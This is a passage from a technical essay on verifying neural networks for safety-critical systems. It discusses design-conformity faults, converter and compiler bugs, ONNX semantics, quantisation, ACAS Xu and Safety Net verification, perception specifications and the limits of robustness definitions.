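The standard catalogue of mistakes is *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019). It draws on 1,059 Stack Overflow posts and GitHub issues and interviews with 20 developers, and a survey of another 21 developers confirmed it. Two of its five main categories matter most for design conformity: faults in the model, such as a missing or wrong layer, and faults in tensors and inputs, such as a wrong shape. One interviewee said that people seldom got the whole architecture wrong and more often picked a type of layer that did not suit the input. A conformity check would miss that mistake if the design document contained it too.

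*An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) counts reproduced faults by the categories of this taxonomy. Wrong activation functions outnumber missing, redundant or wrong layers by 5 to 1 in one dataset and by 16 to 3 in another. Checks of shapes and parameter counts are likely to miss wrong activation functions, because exchanging one common activation function, such as ReLU, for another usually changes neither.

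The datasets are small, and their faults may not be typical. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) examined five such datasets and, according to Gwardys's summary, only a minority of the faults met the paper's conditions for realism.

Automatic tests can find some faults even without a design document. Gwardys's library runs 18 checks on a model and a single batch of data. On 191 models from families not used in its development, it detected 78% of deliberately inserted bugs, compared with 48% for a tool that monitors the training run. Among real bugs, however, only 3 of 28 reproduced PyTorch bugs from Stack Overflow and 3 of 18 silent training errors from a second collection were of a kind such checks could find. None of the 18 checks compares a network with its design, so the swapped block would probably pass them all.

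### Faults that converters and compilers add

A network that matches its design after training can still change before it runs in the car, when a converter translates it into another format and a compiler turns it into fast code for a particular chip.

Jajal and colleagues asked 92 engineers about such tools. Of the 54 who answered the question about ONNX, 59% commonly ran into problems. Jajal and colleagues then analysed 200 closed bug reports, half about the converter from PyTorch to ONNX and half about the one from TensorFlow. About 75% of the defects were in the step that replaces each operator with its ONNX equivalent. In 33% of the reported failures, the converter produced a model that no longer represented the original.

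These are shares of reported bugs, so they don't measure how often conversions fail. Jajal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 10 of 36 conversions between frameworks failed. The newest figures look much better. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted four image classifiers and a text classifier with ExecuTorch, LiteRT, ONNX Runtime and TensorRT. All 34 conversions that strictly kept 32-bit floating point gave the same top answer as the original on every input, which was 7,854 images for the image classifiers and 1,938 sentences for the text classifier.

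Rane used well-known public models, though, and Jajal and colleagues found that faulty conversions are associated with unusual models, so a team with a custom detector cannot assume a rate of zero. Even among the public models, Rane found five converter defects that stopped a model from being built or loaded. In two of these cases, the export succeeded and the defect appeared only when the runtime loaded the file.

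Compilers produce silent errors as well. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, looked at 296 high-priority PyTorch bug reports from one year. In 19.2% of them, the compiled model gave wrong outputs without any error message. They then studied 116 confirmed bugs of this type:

| Where the compiler went wrong | Share of 116 bugs |
|---|---|
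| Translating operators into low-level code | 37.9% |
| Managing memory | 33.6% |
| Building or reusing the operator graph | 19.8% |

Together, five leading tools for testing compilers found only 33.8% of the bugs in the benchmark and none of the graph bugs. In one graph bug, a small model was supposed to return the next number from the list 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 at each call. The compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 because the compiler reused an outdated graph. A comparison that runs each program once would have missed this bug, so the comparison with the reference has to call the compiled program repeatedly, as the car will.

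### What ONNX leaves open

To tell whether a converter has changed what a network computes, an engineer needs to know what the original file was supposed to compute. The ONNX project publishes a specification that it describes as normative for the format's semantics. But Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that ONNX keeps changing and has no formal semantics, meaning no mathematically exact definition of what each file computes.

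The task is large, since *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) counted 193 ONNX operators. Valot and colleagues place ONNX roughly at the first of their four levels, and even at that level some operator definitions lack critical details. An ONNX file also records the number format of every tensor, but ONNX does not define what happens when a result falls outside that format's range, so two runtimes could handle an overflow differently and both follow the specification.

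ONNX includes a program that checks model files. According to the project's own security assurance case, loading a model does not run the checker, and a model that passes the check may still contain nodes that violate the specification.

A working group called SONNX (Safe ONNX), formed in 2024, is trying to define precise semantics for a subset of the ONNX operators. The French research institute IRT Saint Exupéry leads it jointly with Airbus, according to the institute's internship notice *Proposition stage IRT* (2025). In *SONNX*, a 2026 conference talk, Jenn described the aim as meeting industrial and safety needs without departing from the standard.

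The public repository *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* shows the group's method. The group describes each operator in words, formulas and examples, then formally specifies its mathematics in Why3, a tool for proving programs correct. It then writes a concrete implementation, proves that it follows the specification, and extracts C code from it. Critical Software's *Dependable AI*, a company announcement by one of the group's members, adds that a second paper does the same for whole graphs. When engineers test faster implementations, they could use the verified code as the reference that the layer-by-layer comparison needs.

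Roy and colleagues report that the group had announced no release date as of 2026. The example network in the repository is a logistic regression, which is far smaller than a pedestrian detector. For now, a team that uses ONNX has to write down the missing semantics itself, at least for the operators in its network.

*Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) extends the exchange format NNEF so that a reviewer can trace how engineers divided a trained network's computations among parallel processors.

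### Pruning and quantisation

Some changes made before the network is deployed in the car are deliberate, such as pruning, which removes weights that contribute little. Setting single weights to zero changes the network's function but leaves its graph and shapes the same. Removing whole channels also changes the structure. For example, cutting the first convolution from 16 channels to 12 leaves 3·3·3·12 + 12 = 336 parameters, and the second block must then accept 12 channels. The pruned network no longer matches the original design, so the team needs an updated design to check it against.

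Quantisation replaces floating-point numbers with small integers. In a simple version, the program stores each weight w as an integer q between −127 and 127 and computes with s·q, where s is a fixed step. With s = 0.01, rounding changes a weight by at most 0.005. Each output of the first convolution is a sum of 27 products, so if the pixel values lie between 0 and 1, rounding the weights shifts the output by at most 27 · 0.005 = 0.135. Later layers can amplify this shift, and in a deep network, worst-case bounds calculated this way soon become too large to be useful.

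Rane's experiment shows that quantisation can change many of a network's answers while barely changing its accuracy. ONNX Runtime's 8-bit version of the classifier ResNet 50 was only 0.15 percentage points less accurate than the original, but its top answer differed on 4.07% of the images. It corrected 102 of the original's errors, introduced 114 new ones, and replaced one wrong answer with another in roughly a hundred further cases. The quantised network's answers also depend on the sample images that the tool uses to choose its step sizes. Two versions made by the same method with different sets of 256 sample images disagreed on 3.44% of the test images.

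Most of the changed answers were on images where the original's two best scores were close. This is expected because if quantisation shifts every score by at most ε, the top answer cannot change when it leads by more than 2ε. Rane therefore proposes testing each quantised version on the 200 images where those two scores are closest, and failing it if any answer changes. All 40 versions of the image classifiers that changed at least 0.5% of answers failed this test, and all 27 exact versions passed. For a pedestrian detector, the equivalent would be images in which a pedestrian only just passes the confidence threshold.

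A moving system adds another difficulty, because each output influences the next input. *When Faster VLA Deployment Changes Closed-Loop Behavior* (2026) compared a robot controller in PyTorch with its ONNX export over 300 attempts in each of two groups of tasks. Success rates were nearly equal in one group, at 73.3% and 74.0%. In the other, they fell from 56.7% with PyTorch to 33.0% with the export. The experiment did not isolate the cause, so the export itself may not have caused the drop. An earlier version had outputs very similar to PyTorch's at each step (a cosine similarity of about 0.98) but never completed a task. This is a reason to repeat the parking car's simulated drives with the deployed model, even if its outputs agree with the trained model's on individual images.

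### Bounding the difference

Valot and colleagues show how to carry a test result over from the trained model to the deployed one, a step that the draft aviation rules require. Let f be the true answer, h₁ the trained model and h₂ the deployed one. For every input,

|f − h₂| ≤ |f − h₁| + |h₁ − h₂|

so if the limit on the error is 1.0 and the trained model's largest error is 0.55, the deployed model may deviate from the trained one by almost 0.45. Other metrics have similar formulas, and the strictest one sets the margin.

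They applied this to a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. The strictest metric allowed a deviation of up to 0.008. On 4,288 test samples, the 32-bit version on an embedded processor deviated by at most 0.0000007. Versions with 16-bit floating-point numbers or with 16-bit or 14-bit integers also passed. Versions with 12-bit or 10-bit integers failed, and so did the version in BF16, a 16-bit format with fewer digits of precision.

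With this approach, whoever checks the deployed model needs only the trained model's outputs and the margin, not the true answers. But the bound holds only for the samples, and Valot and colleagues leave it to future research to prove a bound for all inputs.

Such a proof would instead have to determine whether any input x in a given set makes |h₁(x) − h₂(x)| exceed ε. A verifier, a program that tries to prove a property of a network or find an input that violates it, can in principle do this. VNN-LIB is the standard language for writing such queries. Version 1.0 allowed only one network per query, so engineers had to merge both models into one file and verify that instead of the file they deployed. Roy and colleagues designed version 2.0 to accept several networks and let engineers declare two of them equal or isomorphic. Version 2.0 also lets engineers specify the number format, which matters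 because a proof about real numbers may not hold once values are rounded.

A proof of this kind doesn't replace the structural checks, because a VNN-LIB query is designed to restrict only the function a network computes. Two networks with quite different layers can satisfy the same query.

### A perfect match with a bad detector

The parking detector usually failed to recognise animals because its training data contained none, and it would have done so even if it had matched its design perfectly.

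In ISO 26262, verification means checking each design phase against the specification from the previous phase, so that a chain of checks leads from the code back to the hazards. Salay and Czarnecki explain that a neural network breaks this chain because training fits its weights to examples instead of verifying them against a requirement. A specification covers every possible input, whereas a training set contains only examples that nobody can guarantee are representative.

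Better records do not show that the trained network matches its design either. Aravantinos and Diehl also proposed a model of the operating environment, with entries such as "roundabout" and "one-way street", to link the requirements to the training images. The safety conference SAFECOMP rejected their paper in 2019, and they published the reviews with it. One reviewer objected that the environment model gives no confidence that the trained network will fulfil its requirements.

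## Whether the network meets its behavioural specification

Behavioural correctness, the second sense of "correct", concerns a network's outputs, and engineers can judge it only against a specification. Some networks have a good specification, but pedestrian detectors do not, which is the main reason the word "correct" in the parking claim is so hard to support.

### The form of a specification

Let f be the function that the trained network computes. Most behavioural properties have the form

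f(x) ∈ S for every input x in D

where D is a set of inputs and S is a set of acceptable outputs. A benchmark from Collins Aerospace gives a simple example. Its networks estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. Some of its properties say that if the readings lie within given ranges (D), the estimate must lie within an expected range (S).

A single counterexample, an input in D whose output lies outside S, refutes the property. A proof has to cover all of D, which usually contains far too many inputs to try one by one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest between verifiers that includes the Collins benchmark. Seven tools settled all 62 queries about the Collins networks. The property held in 45 queries and failed in 17.

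Some properties compare two inputs. Monotonicity, for example, requires that a larger input never leads to a smaller output. This property still fits the standard form if engineers treat the two inputs as one long input and two copies of the network as one larger network.

A specification is full if it covers every input that can occur in operation and rules out every unacceptable output, and partial otherwise. For example, "the estimated life is never negative" is a partial specification, because a network that always outputs zero satisfies it.

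### Collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft (the intruder) is nearby, it recommends a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict". A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The developers first stored these recommendations in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware. They then trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 MB.

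In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked these networks with a verifier they had built. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous recommendations and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU units in total. Its five inputs are the distance ρ and direction θ to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading ψ, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for the five recommendations, and the system picks the one with the lowest score.

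Because every input has a physical meaning, engineers can write rules about them. Property 3 says that if the intruder is directly ahead and coming closer, the network must not report "clear of conflict". In symbols, D contains all inputs with

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

where distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. S contains every list of five scores in which some other recommendation scores lower than "clear of conflict".

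Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some of them on many networks and some on only one. These five show the range of results:

| Property | Networks | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | Holds for 41, no answer for 4 |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Fails for 35, holds for 1 |
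| 3. If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network never reports "clear of conflict" | 42 | Holds for all |
| 7. If the vertical separation is large, the network never recommends a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| 8. If the vertical separation is large and the last recommendation was "weak left", the network repeats it or reports "clear of conflict" | 1 | Fails |

The two failures had different causes. The counterexample to property 8 was an input on which the network's output differed from the lookup table's, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, Katz and colleagues concluded that the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous recommendation, so after recommending a turn they may recommend another even when the intruder is far away. The specification for property 2 was therefore stricter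 than it needed to be. A verifier can only show that a network and its specification conflict, so people have to decide which one to change.

Verification has become much faster since then. The 41 proofs of property 1 took almost 110 hours in total. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 queries about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. At least 36 of these failures should be the ones that Katz and colleagues already found.

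Property 3, one of the ten, covers about one forty-millionth by volume of the range that property 7 allows, which includes distances up to 60,760 feet, all angles, and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. It also covers rather unusual encounters, in which the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. Unless they are at different heights, they will collide in less than a second, and no turn will help much. The proof of property 3 is valid, but it is a sanity check on the network and gives little evidence of how well the network avoids collisions.

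### Checking every entry in the table

For collision avoidance, the table that the networks replace is a much fuller specification than ten rules. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center use this kind of table as their specification. They built their system for HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source versions of the real collision-avoidance systems. HCAS recommends turns, and VCAS recommends climbs and descents.

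A "Safety Net" combines a network with a small lookup table:

1. The team trains the network on every entry of the reference table. It holds back no test data, because the network only has to memorise the table.
2. It runs the trained network on every entry and compares the results with the reference.
3. It stores the correct answer for every entry that the network gets wrong.
4. In flight, the program rounds the current situation to the nearest entry. If the small table has an answer for that entry, the program uses it, and otherwise it asks the network.

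| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Errors that the small tables correct (calculated) | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
| Size of networks and small tables | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Training time on one workstation | about 77 hours | about 269 hours |
| Average time per answer on the processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

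Running the network on all 36 million VCAS inputs one at a time would take less than half an hour at 46 microseconds per answer, and it would not require a verifier. The system only has to give one answer per second in flight, so it is also easily fast enough on this workstation.

Christensen and colleagues varied the number of layers, their width and the activation function. Three to five layers of 50 to 100 units worked best, but the architecture only affected how many errors the small table had to store. Even a very poor network would give a correct system, though its table would be almost as large as the original. So the claim that the system agrees with the reference table does not depend on the network's architecture.

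The approach meets EASA's requirement to limit how much worse a model performs on new inputs than on its training data, because the network never receives new inputs. Christensen and colleagues describe this gap as zero by construction, but the guarantee depends on several conditions.

**The inputs must be few enough to list.** HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, which removes two of ACAS Xu's input variables. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion inputs to check per network. At 20 microseconds each, checking one network would take only about seven hours. Memory is the harder problem, because both the network and its table of errors would grow.

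**Rounding must be harmless.** HCAS divides directions into steps of 9 degrees, and its longest distance steps are 8,000 feet. It therefore treats an intruder 51,000 feet away as if it were 48,000 feet away. The original tables interpolate between entries, so a Safety Net's advice can differ from theirs at those points. An earlier version from 2021 avoided this problem by dividing the inputs into 304,000 boxes and using verifiers to check the network across each entire box, but it covered only one time value and fixed speeds.

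The sweep shows that the system agrees with the reference table, but the table must also be correct. If the table recommends a bad turn, the Safety Net will recommend it too.

### Why a pedestrian detector is different

It is impossible to test every image a camera could produce. For colour images of 384 by 640 pixels, with 256 brightness levels in each of three channels, the number of possible images has about 1.8 million digits. Verifiers can handle huge sets of inputs, but only if someone can define the set.

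For the parking detector, S is manageable because the braking requirement determines which object lists are acceptable. D is harder to define because it would have to contain exactly those images that show a pedestrian within the safety distance. No known formula distinguishes those images from all other possible arrays of pixels.

This leads to an argument that nobody can prove the behavioural correctness of a perception network:

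1. A proof needs mathematical definitions of D and S.
2. Nobody can define "image of a pedestrian" mathematically. Salay and Czarnecki cite evidence that rules capture human categories like this only in part, and that people also need examples.
3. As Aravantinos and Diehl argued about detailed requirements, a team that had such a definition would not need a neural network.

The third step is the weakest, because a definition can exist without being a practical program. ACAS Xu had a complete table, but its developers still wanted networks to save memory. Another benchmark in the verification competition concerns networks that predict how to run a power grid. Physical laws and equipment limits determine whether a predicted solution is acceptable, but they do not provide a quick way to find an acceptable one. The best tool settled 68 of the 69 queries about these networks, so a useful network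 can also have a checkable specification.

The argument's third step is unnecessary, because there is no full property to prove without a definition of D. The actual conclusion is that nobody can state what "correct" means here for all images, which is a more basic problem than a slow verifier.

People can judge individual images, and Salay and Czarnecki remark that everyone is an expert on recognising pedestrians. This ability is enough to label test images, but not to define D.

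There are three main replies to the argument. They all give up the full specification and prove something narrower.

### Partial specifications

An engineer can often say something about correct detections without defining a pedestrian. The possible rules include:

- **Size.** In a simple camera model, an object of height H at distance d appears F·H/d pixels tall, where F is the camera's focal length in pixels. With F = 600, a person 1.7 metres tall and 5 metres away takes up 204 pixels. A rule can require that the height and distance of every reported pedestrian imply a real height between, say, 0.5 and 2.2 metres.
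- **Position.** The bottom of the box around a pedestrian must be on the ground.
- **Invariance.** If the image is a mirror image of another, the reported boxes must also be mirror images of each other.

These rules can apply to every possible image, so D is no longer a problem, but they depend on assumptions about the world. The size rule assumes that nothing hides part of the person, and the position rule can fail on a ramp if the software assumes a flat floor.

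A more serious weakness is that a detector that never reports anyone satisfies all three rules. The rules can expose impossible or inconsistent detections, but the hazard in the car park is a missed pedestrian. To rule out misses, the specification needs at least some images that a person has confirmed contain a pedestrian. The mirror rule then becomes more useful, because the detector must also find the confirmed pedestrian in the mirrored image. Robustness, the most common substitute for a full specification, similarly starts from a labelled image and requires acceptable outputs for small changes to it.

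### Specifications through a simulator or generative model

It is hard to tell from pixels whether an image shows a pedestrian. Going in the other direction is easier, because a simulator that draws a scene already knows what is in it. Let G be a program that turns a scene description s, such as the pedestrian's position, into an image. Let z stand for everything else that affects the image, such as light and background. The property becomes

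f(G(s, z)) ∈ S(s) for every s in D and every z in Z

where S(s) contains the acceptable outputs for scene s and Z contains the permitted values of z. D is now a set of positions and distances, as in ACAS Xu. If G is itself a neural network, a verifier can treat G and f as one larger network with only a few inputs.

Several benchmarks in the 2026 competition follow this idea or a close relative of it. The table gives the results of the best-scoring tools:

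| Benchmark | What varies | Holds | Fails | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cGAN | Distance to a vehicle ahead, and four numbers for the surroundings | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| LinearizeNN | Position and heading of a taxiing aircraft, and two numbers for the surroundings | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Dist-shift | How far a handwritten digit is slanted | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| MetaRoom | Movement of a camera in a room | 93 | 6 | 1 |

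Current tools can often settle whether a network meets its behavioural specification, at least for small images. It is less clear what the results mean for a real camera.

In the cGAN benchmark, one network generates an image of a vehicle at a given distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The property requires the estimate to be close to the requested distance. But the developers trained the two networks together, so a proof shows only that their outputs are consistent. If the property fails, the error may be in the image rather than the estimate. A parking team would have to use a detector trained separately from the generator, and would still have to check that the generator places the vehicle at the requested distance.

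The LinearizeNN property is that a steering network stays close to a simpler, piecewise linear model of it. This can help with a later analysis of the aircraft's path, but it does not show that the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

MetaRoom calculates its images from a dense cloud of measured points rather than with a neural network, which removes one source of doubt. However, Ladner and colleagues give a typical camera movement of a hundredth of a millimetre, which the parking car covers in about four microseconds at its top speed. The benchmark also simplifies the problem by recording only the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement. A proof is still valid because it covers more images than the camera could produce, but a counterexample may be an image that no camera movement would create.

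All of these approaches assume that the generated images represent the real ones. A proof applies to a real image x only if, for some s in D and z in Z, G(s, z) is x or is close enough to x that the difference does not matter. Four numbers are unlikely to capture every coat, pushchair and shadow in a car park. The team can compare generated images with real ones, but only for a sample. The safety argument therefore combines a proof about the generated images with a statistical claim about how well they match real ones, and the statistical claim may well be the weaker part.

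### Specifications in terms of concepts

The third reply describes D with concepts that people use, such as "head" and "legs". Suppose the team can calculate two numbers from the network's internal values, c_head(x) and c_legs(x), that are high when the image shows a head or legs. It can then state the property

if c_head(x) ≥ t and c_legs(x) ≥ t, then f(x) reports a pedestrian

for some threshold t. This rule applies to real images and needs no generator. It also resembles what a human reviewer would look for. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a person who can follow a model's reasoning can spot "bad logic" in it without a specification.

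The rule depends on the two numbers tracking heads and legs. Suppose a pedestrian in dark trousers stands in a dark corner and c_legs stays below t. The image is then outside D, so the property still holds even if the detector misses the pedestrian. The same happens if a parked car hides the pedestrian's legs. A proof of this property covers only the step from the concepts to the decision, so the team still needs tests to show that the network recognises the concepts.

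## What robustness means and what it does not

A network can tolerate slight sensor noise and still fail in fog, so "robust" has no definite meaning in the parking claim until someone specifies which changes to the camera image the detector has to withstand.

### Robustness around one input

Let f(x) be the class that a network assigns to the input x. The network is locally robust at x with radius ε if

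f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Researchers call the set of all such x′ the ball around x. Its shape depends on how they measure distance. The L∞ distance is the largest change in any single number of the input. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Suppose a classifier outputs "pedestrian" whenever 2x₁ − x₂ is positive. At the input (3, 1), this expression equals 5. The nearest input where it equals zero is (1, 2), so the L2 robustness radius is √5, or about 2.24. This agrees with the formula |w·x + b| / ‖w‖ that *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) gives for linear classifiers. The L∞ radius is only 5/3, or about 1.67, because an L∞ ball allows both coordinates to change by the full radius at once.

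For images with pixel values from 0 to 1, a common L∞ radius is 8/255, which lets every colour value change by up to 8 brightness levels. A safety engineer could use a ball of this radius for sensor noise or compression errors, which alter the whole image slightly. The ball does not cover a dead pixel that turns from white to black, because each of the pixel's three colour values changes by 1. The L2 distance of that change is √3, about 1.73, so an L2 ball suits damage to a few pixels better.

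The parking detector returns a list of objects, so the condition becomes f(x′) ∈ S, where S again contains the acceptable lists. This version is stricter, since a network that makes the same error throughout the ball satisfies the first formula but not this one.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes a robustness certificate as a yes-or-no answer for one input and one radius. Researchers summarise many such answers as certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a tool has proved robust at a stated radius ε.

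### How large ε can be

The definition is useful only if the right answer stays the same throughout the ball. At an L∞ radius of 0.5, a uniformly grey image lies in the ball around every image, so a classifier that is robust around every image must give them all the same answer.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that robustness proofs can guarantee wrong answers even at smaller radii. They took a handwritten-digit network with 87% certified accuracy at ε = 0.4 and altered digits within that radius so that people would see different digits. The network agreed with people on 60% of the digits altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand. The proofs were valid, but they guaranteed the original answer for images that now showed another digit. The changes made by hand altered people's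 answers for 88% of the digits at ε = 0.4 and 26% at ε = 0.3.

Even the usual perturbation limit of 8/255 is too large for some images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and showed people the images that had fooled it. From this small study, they estimated that about 10% of all attacked images no longer fit their original label. People would therefore score about 90% on this test, compared with 74% for the network.

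The same thing can happen in a car park when a pedestrian in a dark coat stands in a dark corner. If no pixel differs from the background by more than 10 brightness levels, the images with and without the pedestrian are at most 10/255 apart. When ε is 5/255 or more, the ε-balls around the two images overlap, and no detector can give the right answer throughout both. A well-lit pedestrian would allow a much larger ε, so a single value for all images will be too strict for some or too lax for others.

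A better distance measure would be hard to construct. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing one that always places inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes is as hard as solving the recognition task. This is because a program with such a measure could classify any image by finding the nearest labelled example.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises researchers to set the radius ε carefully. A benchmark's ε is not based on the parking car's camera, so engineers could measure that camera's noise in dim light and derive ε from it. They could then ask people to label images altered by the full ε.

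### Robustness at every input

A local result covers the surroundings of one image. Global robustness is a condition on all pairs of nearby inputs:

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ δ whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here F(x) is the list of scores the network uses to pick a class. The condition cannot require the class itself to stay the same everywhere, because a classifier with two possible answers must switch between them somewhere. Global robustness suits networks with few inputs, such as a controller that must not turn the wheel sharply when a sensor reading changes slightly.

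A Lipschitz bound L gives such a guarantee for every ε, with δ = Lε. It also gives a local radius. If L holds for every score and the highest score exceeds the next highest by m, the class cannot change within a distance of m/(2L). With L = 10 and m = 0.4, this radius is 0.02, or about five brightness levels in L∞ distance. A program in the car could calculate it for each frame from the scores alone. However, L has to hold even where the scores change fastest, so elsewhere the calculated radius can be far smaller than the true one.

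### Changes that mean something

Pixel distances are a poor measure of weather or camera movement. Brightening an image by 0.2 puts it far outside a ball of radius 8/255, although the change would hardly bother a person. A slight rotation can turn pixels along an edge from black to white. Pixel distances can also fail to reflect a change in what the image shows. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, and this change had the same L2 norm as random noise that left the bird visible.

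The alternative is to describe the change directly. Let T(x, s) be the image x after a change of strength s, where s could be an angle of rotation, an amount of added brightness or the width of a blur. Semantic robustness means that

f(T(x, s)) ∈ S for every s between stated limits

An engineer can compare these limits with the operational design domain, for instance by asking how far a loose camera might tilt, but cannot do the same with "8/255". Each kind of change needs its own result, and so does each combination, such as a tilted camera in fog.

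### The 2026 steering study

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, tried this on networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering command. At points along two simulated roads, they rendered the same view in clear weather and in fog, at night or in low sun. Their perturbation set blends the two images:

x(s) = x_clear + s·(x_condition − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1

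Each road has two networks, one trained on clear images and the other on images from all four conditions. The networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU units.

The car has 0.668 metres to spare on either side when centred in its lane. At speed v and with wheelbase ℓ, a steering error Δ that lasts T seconds moves it sideways by v²T²Δ/(2ℓ). With v = 8.94 metres per second, ℓ = 3.005 metres and T = 1.85 seconds, the largest tolerable error is 0.84 degrees. Ghalan and colleagues used CROWN, an algorithm for calculating guaranteed limits on a network's output, to bound how far the disturbance could shift the steering at each point. They certified a network if the average shift along the route could not exceed 0.84 degrees, even if s differed from point to point.

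They also drove every case in the simulator at full strength:

| Network | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear images only | Stayed in lane, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Highway, all conditions | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified |
| Arterial road, clear images only | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
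| Arterial road, all conditions | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, certified |

The calculation and the drive agree in ten of the twelve cases. Ghalan and colleagues fitted T to laps on the highway, so the results there are weaker evidence than they seem, although the verdicts hold for a range of T values. The team used the same T on the arterial road, where four of six cases agree.

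In the other two cases, some pattern of varying fog strength along the road pushes the average error to about 1.2 times the tolerance, but no uniform strength does. The simulator's fog is uniform, but real fog can be patchy, so asking for the stronger guarantee seems reasonable.

The title refers to the network trained only on clear images of the arterial road. Its average error was 0.69 times the tolerance in full fog, but 1.01 times at s = 0.41. In low sun, it was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times at s = 0.60. Nobody has yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failures lay between the test cases. This doesn't quite explain the results, because the car left its lane at full strength, where the average error was within the tolerance, so the average must not have reflected whatever went wrong in those laps.

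The certificate also does not cover errors the network makes in clear weather. On the arterial road, the network trained on all conditions strayed 0.40 metres from the lane centre in clear weather. In low sun, where it was certified, it strayed 0.67 metres, the entire allowance.

The blended images also don't match what a camera sees at dusk. The simulator switches the headlights on at night, so a half-strength blend shows a half-lit road with headlights at half power. Ghalan and colleagues had tried a physical formula for fog, but the network reacted far more strongly to it than to the rendered fog, even though the images matched fairly well. They left out rain because the simulator draws it at random. The study covers only steering at a constant 20 miles per hour, but it shows that a verifier can handle a whole range of weather for a small driving network.

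### Correctness, new data and retraining

A classifier that always answers "no pedestrian" is perfectly robust at every radius. Real robust networks are better than that, but they can still disagree with people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used 1,008 images, each generated to make two of four robust classifiers give different confident answers, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each classifier matched the people's choices about half the time.

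That figure is not as bad as it sounds, because exactly one of two disagreeing classifiers matches each choice, so the overall average has to be 50%. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to generate the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

Robustness is also different from generalisation, which means performing well on new data. A robustness proof for one image covers only the images in the ball around it. The parking detector that missed animals could have been robust and still missed them in every slightly altered image.

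Training a network for robustness can make it less accurate on new images. The usual method is adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks trained for robustness with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the robust networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks with the same or a closely related architecture. In a car park, a network with such a loss could miss more pedestrians in good conditions.

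Robustness also does not imply that training is stable. If one training run produced a classifier that always answers "yes" and the next produced one that always answers "no", both classifiers would be perfectly robust, but the training would be highly unstable. Ghalan and colleagues trained sixteen more networks for the arterial road, in two sizes and from eight random starting points. None passed a driving test stricter than the original.

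### Why Monte Carlo dropout is not evidence of robustness

The dropout estimate that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use as evidence of "model robustness" comes from a method called Monte Carlo dropout. The network runs many times on the same image, each time with a different random selection of units switched off. If f_t(x) is the score in run t, the mean and the spread over N runs are

μ(x) = (1/N) Σ f_t(x) and v(x) = (1/N) Σ (f_t(x) − μ(x))²

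*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), for instance, used 50 runs. A small v means the network gives similar scores whichever units are missing. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance combine this uncertainty with estimates of how complete the data are and how well they cover the operating conditions, and update the result while the car drives.

The formula contains only one input, x, whereas robustness compares x with its neighbours. A small network shows that the two can come apart completely. Let its score be

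F(x) = 1 − 100·ReLU(x − 0.5)

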